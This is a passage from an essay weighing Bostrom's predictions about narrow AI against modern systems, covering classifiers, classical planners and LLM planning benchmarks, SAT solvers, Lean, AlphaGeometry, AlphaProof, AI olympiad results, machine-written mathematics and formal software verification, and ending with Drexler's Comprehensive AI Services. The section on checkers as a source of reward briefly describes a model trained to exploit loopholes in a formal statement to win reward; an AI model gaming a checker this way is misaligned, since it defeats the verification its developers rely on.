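All these classifiers are narrow by the everyday definition. A reward model outputs one number, so it cannot translate a letter, and it would need retraining to detect spam. But many are no longer products of narrow AI. OpenAI made InstructGPT's reward model by replacing the last layer of a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights. The FineWeb-Edu filter adds a simple formula to a small pretrained language network, and Llama 3 produced its training labels.

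This weakens them as evidence for Bostrom's claim. They show that developers of general-purpose models need components with narrow jobs, but in these cases developers borrowed from general systems to make narrow ones, as they did with Aidoc's scan reader. Residual connections and simple text filters are better evidence, because researchers developed both before general-purpose assistants existed, and both were then used to build those assistants.

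General-purpose models may eventually take over some of these jobs, since they can also judge a web page or an answer. In the DataComp-LM experiment, asking a language model worked less well than counting words, but that result is from 2024 and today's models are much better at this. The amount of computation needed is a more lasting obstacle. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so running the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 20 times the training computation at which the European Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose, and most of it would be used on pages that the filter then discards.

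## Logistics and robot planning: planners

Planners are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Engineers first wrote them for robots and later for logistics. Well-known cases are Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, and DART, the military scheduling tool that Bostrom cites.

### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute in California opened an AI centre in 1966 and soon committed to building a wheeled robot called Shakey. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the project required basic research in planning, language processing and machine vision. Shakey moved through a few specially prepared rooms and pushed boxes around. A program called STRIPS worked out the steps needed to reach a given goal, such as getting a box into a certain room.

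The robot had little practical use, and in the 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved money out of robotics. But other researchers adopted the way STRIPS describes actions, and planners still use a version of it. Members of the same project also invented A*, a shortest-path method that many route-finders use.

### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

To move an army overseas, staff officers compile a database of units and cargo with their routes and dates, then check whether the available ships and aircraft can deliver everything in time. In *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) describe a system their companies built hurriedly for this purpose in the autumn of 1990, before the Gulf War. The US military's transport and European commands used it that winter. An officer could edit the database, simulate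 the transport, find a bottleneck and try again. With DART and similar new tools, the time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes.

Bostrom reports a claim by DARPA that DART alone more than paid back the agency's thirty-year investment in AI. The claim seems to rest on a former director's remark rather than a calculation. The National Research Council traces it to *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), by AAAI, the American association of AI researchers. That report paraphrases the director as saying that DART "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". The Council does not name the director or give a figure for the savings. AAAI wrote the report to advise the agency on which AI research to fund next. Steve Cross, one of the two people who suggested the meeting behind the report, had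 also written one of the proposals that led to DART.

DART would have had to repay a large sum. According to the Council's tables, DARPA spent about $735 million on AI from 1984 to 1988 alone. In an interview, Reis (2007), who directed DARPA during the war, picked out two wartime projects, a computer simulation of a tank battle and an infrared marker to protect vehicles from friendly fire, but not DART. One might expect a director to remember a program that had paid for three decades of research, though an interview given sixteen years later is weak evidence.

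It is also unclear how much of DART was AI. AAAI credits AI research with major contributions and mentions DART's planning techniques. Berliner and colleagues also mention "intelligent systems technologies", but the main benefits they list are faster workstations, a modern database, a graphical interface and a design that other software could connect to. They add that older systems already performed all the major functions in some form. They usually use "the planner" to mean an officer, not a program. DART was evidently useful, but it is a doubtful example of a planner in Bostrom's sense.

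### Planning with three blocks

In classical planning, the tradition that began with STRIPS, a state is a list of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it deletes and adds. If action a is possible in state s, the next state is

s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a),

which means the old list without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and every goal fact is true at the end.

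Suppose that blocks A and B stand on a table and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block can move only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. This plan works:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C on A; C clear | C on A | C on table; A clear |
| Move B from the table to C | B on table; B clear; C clear | B on table; C clear | B on C |
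| Move A from the table to B | A on table; A clear; B clear | A on table; B clear | A on B |

Achieving one goal and then the other fails even on this small problem. A program that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. A program that starts with "B on C" can make that move at once, but this leaves A underneath both blocks. STRIPS worked on goals one at a time and produced roundabout plans for such problems.

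Modern planners search through possible states and use an estimate of each state's distance to the goal to decide where to look next. A common way to get the estimate is to assume that actions never make a true fact false, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

| First move | Estimated steps left | True steps left |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

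The estimate for the last move is too low because the program still counts B as being on C after taking it off. But it correctly favours moving C to the table. Planners need such guidance because the number of states grows very quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and ten have about 59 million.

### Why a general method has narrow uses

The program derives its estimates from the lists of preconditions and effects, so it works for any problem that can be written in that form, not just those involving blocks. Researchers write these problems in a standard notation called PDDL, in which a domain file defines the possible actions and a task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The same planner can route lorries, schedule lifts or direct planetary rovers without any change to its code.

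A planner is limited by its domain file. A person has to decide which facts matter and write down every action correctly. If nobody records that lorries need fuel, the planner will produce plans in which they run out on the road, and each plan will be valid according to the file. Classical planning also assumes that the starting state is fully known and that actions always work as described. These assumptions rarely hold for a robot in a busy building.

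By the everyday definition, a planner supplied with a logistics model is narrow because it cannot schedule lifts until someone writes another model. Its algorithm is general, as AlphaZero's was, although each player AlphaZero produced was narrow. But writing a new model for a planner usually takes far less work than training a new network, so planners were probably the least narrow of the older systems on Bostrom's list.

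### PlanBench, from GPT-4 to o1

A language model needs no domain file, because a user can describe the problem in English, but it may still fail to find a plan. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. GPT-4 solved about a third of its 600 block-stacking problems.

The researchers then disguised the same problems by changing the words but keeping the logic. For instance, "pick up" became "attack" and "stack" became "overcome". GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of these, although changing the names doesn't affect a classical planner. This suggested that GPT-4 had relied on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks instead of working out the consequences of each action.

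OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better in 2024, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, its score fell to about 24%. It correctly labelled only 27% of the unsolvable problems it was given, and produced an impossible plan for more than half of them. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the ordinary problems in a fraction of a second each.

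Researchers' opinions changed more slowly than the scores. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward and concluded that the models still needed to be combined with classical planners to perform consistently.

### Frontier models against competition winners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in its block problems compared with at most 5 in PlanBench's standard ones. It has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the program VAL checked every plan step by step.

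The classical planners were two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition and LAMA, a standard point of comparison. They had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
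| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, came first with ordinary names. Its lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu was small and depended on two domains. Gemini solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in a domain about making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies, and all 45 to Scorpion Maidu's 30 in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts. Scorpion Maidu led by 181 to 156 over the other six domains. Its largest advantage was in coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 31 tasks and Gemini solved 16.

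Both of Gemini's best domains involve repeating the same pattern of actions many times. Spanner is also hard for the usual estimates, which ignore deletions. Each spanner works only once and the worker can't go back for more, but under these estimates one spanner is enough for every nut, so there is no penalty for leaving the others behind. This is probably why LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks.

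The results with random names count against the idea that the newest models only match familiar words. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with random names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, and it may have remembered strategies for them. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so remembered strategies can't explain most of its performance.

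The plans were also long, and several had more than 200 steps. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete only about 13% of 200-step plans without error. GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that this performance requires a lot of computing resources. Each classical planner had 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes on graphics processors. The test also accepted any valid plan. Classical planners still had a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan, and some can prove that no shorter one exists. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores may understate what is now possible.

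### Kambhampati's division of labour

In a 2024 paper whose title begins "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning", Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a language model produces plausible text by something like retrieval from memory, which does not guarantee a correct plan. Asking the model to check its own work did not solve this, because GPT-4 often approved faulty plans.

One proposal is to have the language model suggest a plan and have outside programs check it against a formal description of the domain. If the programs find an error, such as a step whose preconditions do not hold, they send the model a description of it, and the model tries again. No plan reaches the user until it passes. With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of 50 block problems, but only 10% of the disguised ones.

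"Can't plan" is no longer a fair description of the best models. One could reasonably defend the 2024 paper by saying that its claim concerned models that answer immediately, and that reasoning models differ because developers train them with automatic checks of their answers. But anyone who makes this defence accepts that training can produce the missing ability.

The case for outside checking has held up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues relied on VAL to identify the failures. A classical planner that fails normally returns nothing, but a language model may return a long, convincing plan with a mistake at step 140. Checking takes little compute, since the program only has to go through the plan once and test each action's preconditions.

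Such a checker, however, needs the same hand-written model of the domain that made classical planners narrow. No PDDL file exists for tasks such as organising a wedding or reorganising a hospital ward. For these tasks, a user has to rely on the language model's judgement, a person's review, or partial checks such as whether the dates clash.

### Language models that write the planning problem

A language model can also supply the formal description. In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, people write the domain file once. The language model then turns a user's request into a task file, a classical planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into English. For the block problem above, the model would only need to write that C is on A, that A and B are on the table, and what the tower should look like. LLM+P solved most of the test problems, while GPT-4 alone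 failed on most of them.

The planner guarantees only that the plan solves the problem described in the file. If the model leaves out one block when writing the file, the planner will solve a different problem from the one requested. This kind of error is easier to find than a flaw in a long plan, because the file is short enough for a person to read.

In 2023, Lin Guan, Kambhampati and colleagues had GPT-4 write the domain files too. It described more than 40 actions, and after people corrected its mistakes, a classical planner used the descriptions to solve 48 difficult tasks. This reduces the manual work that keeps planners narrow, but someone who understands the domain still has to review the files.

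Another approach is to have the language model write a program for a whole domain. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares two kinds of program. One chooses each action directly and is faster on simple problems. The other guides a search by estimating how good each state is, and solves harder problems. The programs were competitive with conventional planners on easy domains. Once written, a program can solve further problems without calling the language model again.

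By the measure of carry-over, the planner in these systems is an outside tool. This is the clearest way in which Bostrom's prediction about planners has come true, and the tool is useful because it offers guarantees that a language model does not. There is less evidence of planners inside the models themselves. DeepSeek built no planner into R1, yet R1 solved 157 of the 360 tasks.

### Planning inside a language model

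A language model can develop some ability to plan without a separate planner. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the network's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line.

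When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" and didn't rhyme. The chosen word therefore influenced the words before it, as a goal influences the steps of a plan.

LAMA does much more than this. The target in the experiment was only one line away, and the experiment does not show that the model tracked which facts each action would change. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model without the long written reasoning that newer models use for hard problems.

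That written reasoning gives further clues, although it may not reflect everything the network computes. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method never needs more than two moves per block and involves almost no search. It gives the shortest plan in the three-block example, but in general it wastes moves by taking apart towers that were already correct. In other tasks, Gemini combined domain-specific strategies with general problem-solving methods.

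## Theorem proving: solvers

Checking a plan takes a program far less work than writing it takes a model, and in mathematics the gap is even larger. Bostrom's blind proof search had 3,125 combinations to try for a five-line proof but about 8.9 × 10³⁴ for a fifty-line one. At a billion combinations a second, the first search would take about three microseconds and the second about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ years, some 200 million times the age of the universe. But a program given a finished fifty-line proof only has to check fifty steps.

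This difficulty was not obvious at first because early programs worked on small problems. According to Bostrom, the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program, proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and found one proof more elegant than the printed one. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, could in principle handle many kinds of formally stated problem, but such methods rarely worked on larger problems. Later researchers built faster programs for finding answers and separate programs for checking proofs.

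### A satisfiability solver on three variables

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. It either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that none exist. Suppose a host has invited Ann, Ben and Cy to dinner, and the variable a is true if Ann comes, b if Ben comes and c if Cy comes. In the symbols below, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Condition | In symbols |
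|---|---|
| Ann or Ben comes, or both do | a ∨ b |
| If Ann comes, Cy comes | ¬a ∨ c |
| Ann and Cy do not both come | ¬a ∨ ¬c |
| If Ben comes, Cy comes | ¬b ∨ c |

A solver guesses a value and follows the consequences instead of trying all eight combinations. If it guesses that a is true, the second condition makes c true and the third makes c false, so the solver rules out Ann and records ¬a as a new condition. With a false, the first condition makes b true and the fourth makes c true. Ben and Cy therefore come, and the solver needed only one guess.

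Now suppose the host adds that Ben and Cy must not both come (¬b ∨ ¬c). The solver reaches the same point, finds a contradiction and has no guess left to change, so it has proved that no guest list works. Chip designers rely on such proofs. They ask the solver for an input on which a circuit gives the wrong output. If it proves there is none, the circuit is correct for every input.

A hundred true-or-false variables have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, yet solvers often succeed on industrial problems with millions of variables, because each contradiction they find rules out many combinations at once. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on an old question about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². They proved that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue makes all three numbers in some triple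 the same colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes, far too much for a person to read, so they had another program check it.

### What Lean checks

Most mathematics cannot be expressed with a finite list of true-or-false variables, so for more general proofs mathematicians use a proof assistant such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. De Moura had earlier helped build Z3, a solver that extends the SAT method to arithmetic and is used by engineers to check software. Lean therefore came out of the narrow field of verification, years before chat assistants.

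A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's programming language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. The assumptions are then that a = r + r and b = s + s, and the user has to supply a number t for which a + b = t + t. If the user supplies r + s, Lean checks that both sides are equal by the rules of arithmetic and accepts the proof. If the user supplies r × s, it reports an error. Lean can fill in some small steps automatically, but its core, a small program called the kernel, only checks whether each step follows. A user who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the person or program that wrote the proof.

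Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. If someone accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 2 and less than 2, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a worthless proof. People also have to supply far more detail than a journal would require. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, calls such proofs time-consuming and error-prone even for experts.

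### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), by Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University, describes AlphaGeometry, a program that combines a solver with a language model. It writes proofs for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Its deduction engine applies geometric rules to the known facts until nothing new follows, and a second routine works out what the facts imply about angles, lengths and ratios.

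Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't finish because the proof needs a point that is not in the diagram. A new point could go almost anywhere, so the engine can't try every option. The language model suggests D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have matching sides, since AB = AC, BD = CD and they share AD, so the engine deduces that their angles match, including those at B and C.

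The engine also produced the training data. The researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine derive whatever it could, and traced each result back to the points its proof used. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the result, it became an example of a helpful construction. This produced 100 million proofs, none written by people, and about 9 million of them included such constructions.

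They tested the system on 30 IMO problems, along with versions that had parts missing or replaced.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Without the final training on constructions | 23 |
| Without the initial training on all proofs | 21 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine without any added points | 14 |
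| Engine without added points or the algebra routine | 7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |

An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The language model raised the solver's total from 14 to 25, but hand-written rules had already raised it to 18, so seven problems is a fairer measure of what the trained model contributed. The solver mattered at least as much, since the language model only suggested points and could not have finished a proof. In early 2024, specialised training on the solver's output helped much more than broad knowledge did. GPT-4 had far broader knowledge than AlphaGeometry's small model but gave the solver almost no help.

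### AlphaProof's silver medal

AlphaGeometry's formal language covered only part of geometry. For other subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. It treats proving a theorem as a game and chooses moves with a search derived from AlphaZero's. Each move is an instruction to Lean, Lean returns whatever remains to be proved, and the program wins when nothing remains.

A game-playing program can practise by starting another game, but a prover needs new problems. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million written problems into Lean, often in many versions. The translations did not all have to be faithful, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. During the contest, the system also generated variants of the problem it was trying to solve and trained on those.

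At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Each of the six problems is worth 7 points, so together they scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest one, which only five students solved.

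The comparison with students overstates the system's performance in two ways. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. However, Lean checked every step, so nobody had to look for hidden gaps in the proofs.

### General-purpose models at the olympiad

A year later the solver was no longer necessary. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad. That was exactly enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit, and people graded the results.

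*OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes a core team of three researchers who spent two months on the final push. They preferred general methods to specialised mathematical tools, and relied on reinforcement learning and on giving the model more computation while it answered. Google's team prepared its model a little more specifically, giving it a collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems. That is still much less specialised preparation than writing a deduction engine, and less than most contestants do.

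Harmonic's Aristotle, a system built around a solver, also reached that level, producing Lean proofs for five of the six 2025 problems. The general-purpose models did not score higher, but they could answer without anyone first translating the problems into a formal language, and they could also do other work.

Chen reports that in July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese company RedNote, became the first AI to get a perfect score on the olympiad. Huawei said its model had also scored 100%, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026). The olympiad is therefore no longer hard enough to rank the best models.

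### Checkers as a source of reward

A solver can help train a model even if it plays no part in producing the model's later answers. For problems with a numerical answer, the training program can compare the model's final number with the correct one, as DeepSeek's did for R1-Zero, but this also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning. It also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number to compare. A checker such as Lean solves both problems, because the training program can give a score of 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise.

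Such a score is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if all eight attempts at a problem fail, there is no difference to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 57% for p = 10%, 7.7% for p = 1% and 0.8% for p = 0.1%. A model that practised on problems far beyond its ability would therefore waste nearly all its attempts, which explains why AlphaProof trained on easier variants of a hard problem.

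Lean is also much harder to exploit than a reward model, but a proof that uses a loophole in the formal statement earns the same reward as a real one. If the statement contains contradictory assumptions, training will teach the model to exploit them. Developers have to settle the statement in advance, keep the model from changing it, and look for suspiciously short proofs.

DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) by training one language model to find faults in ordinary written proofs and using its verdicts to reward another. The system reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad problems without Lean. This method works on any proof a person could read, including those in fields nobody has formalised, but the grader can be wrong. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so it is unclear how much recent progress came from formal checkers and how much from graders like this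 one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research problems, unlike olympiad problems, have no official solution that a referee can compare with a model's argument. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level questions set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the answers are hard to verify without expert review. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google had also made advances.

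On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000.

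One of the 722 manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 199 pages, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region. (In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis itself, which says that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2.) The 7/8 result came with a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement has only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician can therefore see what Lean has confirmed without working through the 199 pages.

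Many of the other manuscripts had no such backing. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the papers. The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, puts the share with checkable code at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That leaves about 400 papers for people to check. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet gone through the whole collection to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

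Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others depended on a construction from that manuscript, so OpenAI withdrew all three. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Fourteen more papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only mistakes found within days, and experts may take months to read the hardest papers. Another manuscript, a 62-page solution to a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it too.

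By this time the solver's role had changed. In AlphaGeometry, the solver wrote the proof and a language model gave it hints. For the ten results of the summer, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results. The solver's role was now to check the results, and more than half of the October papers did not use one.

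### Fermat's Last Theorem, checked by computer

Formalising a proof so that a computer could check it used to take experts so long that few research papers were checked this way. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, shows why the check matters and how quickly the time required has fallen. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to write the proof in Lean, and mathematicians expected the project to take years.

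In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete version in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics, and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of a general-purpose model worked on it in parallel. They failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The attempt succeeded after the researchers switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps how the theorems depend on each other, so that each copy could see what to prove next. People gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise. By contrast, Galois had earlier described its own author as the "project manager" who had to guide Claude through a whole formalisation.

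Claude produced about six billion tokens of output while working on the proof, and much of it presumably went into failed attempts. This doesn't reduce confidence in the result, because Lean checked the finished proof and a comparison program confirmed that its statement matched the one already in the library. An unreliable model can therefore be used to find proofs as long as the checker is reliable.

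A checker can also help with the search for a proof. Anthropic says that many of Claude's recent new results were developed in Lean and in ordinary language at the same time, and that the model seems to use partial formal proofs to test whether an idea works. By the criterion for carry-over, Lean is an outside tool when used this way, and it also helps to develop the model when its results are used as reward. Both uses fit the weaker sense of Bostrom's prediction about solvers. Neither puts a solver inside the trained model, and the general-purpose models that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs without a solver.

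### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The same division of labour works for software, where a proof can show that a program never does certain things. Companies had long reserved such proofs for a few critical programs because they required so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of different inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Claude turned the tests into formal statements that no input below that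 size could cause a crash, and then proved them. The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs are written for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. Few companies would pay people to write that much proof. Trying to prove that a program is safe also reveals its flaws, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a section of memory, a type of flaw that attackers often exploit.

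Claude worked on compiled code rather than source code, so the proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs. Anthropic's project used a model of RISC-V chips. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, the more complicated design found in most PCs and servers. Leip's team used frontier models guided by human experts.

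These guarantees have limits. A proof that a test program can't crash doesn't cover parts of the library that the test never calls, or show that the library's answers are right. OpenNET adds that the proofs leave out problems caused by several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. They have a commercial interest in this claim, but the mathematics leads to the same conclusion, since no checker can determine whether a formal statement captures what people wanted.

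One part of Anthropic's project shows how people can test a formal specification against existing software. Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a specification of how Python should behave. The specification could have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, perhaps 850 programs, were edge cases the team already knew about.

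## Comprehensive AI Services: the proposal that specialised systems would add up to general intelligence

A proof checker or a classifier can serve a general-purpose model without being general itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that the general-purpose model is unnecessary, because a large enough collection of specialised systems would itself amount to general intelligence. Drexler, who wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, wanted to challenge the usual picture of advanced AI as a single machine pursuing its own goals. The report came out a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2.

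### From services to general intelligence

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He starts with the behaviour someone wants and then asks how to provide it. Most AI in use in 2019 provided services in this sense, including translation, speech recognition and internet search. Complex services can combine simpler ones, and some services only choose and coordinate others.

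If progress in AI lets people automate any human task, it also lets them automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and laying out chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires all-round competence. By 2017 programs were already searching for better network designs, although people still defined the range to search. One set of stable programs could therefore build the next, and AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself.

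Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of services has that ability if one of them develops new services. That service would interpret a request, suggest ways to meet it, build and test a system, and upgrade the system in response to user feedback. Drexler calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

CAIS separates learning from doing. A translation program doesn't have to learn while it works, since its developers can collect experience from every copy and release a better version. Drexler compares such a program to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories would matter little under CAIS, because the development service would do the learning. By Kriuk's standard, each product would still be narrow. The collection would not be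 narrow if programs did the adapting, but if people had to build every new service, CAIS would only describe the existing software industry.

The collection also has to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services by embeddings, as recommenders do with users and films, so that each task lies close to the services that suit it. Suppose the lists have two numbers, one for language and one for images, and a request to describe a photograph is at (0.6, 0.8). The recommenders' formula then gives these scores:

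| Service | Position | Closeness to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Image recognition | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Captioning | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |

The program chooses captioning. If no service came close enough, it would pass the request to a service that trains new models, and if that failed, to a slower one that does new research. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that gradually cover the space of possible tasks. The lookup is fast. He cites an algorithm, used by the retailer Alibaba, that finds 100 close matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds. Placing the request correctly in that space is harder, because the program has to understand what the client wants.

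### A footbridge designed by services

Drexler's main worked example is engineering design, which he divides among services that pass work to one another. Here is how his scheme might handle a town's request for a footbridge (the bridge and the figures are invented):

| Service | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The town's wishes, sketches and questions | A description: 40 metres long, wheelchair-friendly, cheap to maintain |
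| Specification | The description | Exact limits on load, slope, sway and cost |
| Generation | The limits and a library of earlier designs | 10,000 candidate designs |
| Simulation | Each candidate | Its predicted strength, sway and cost |
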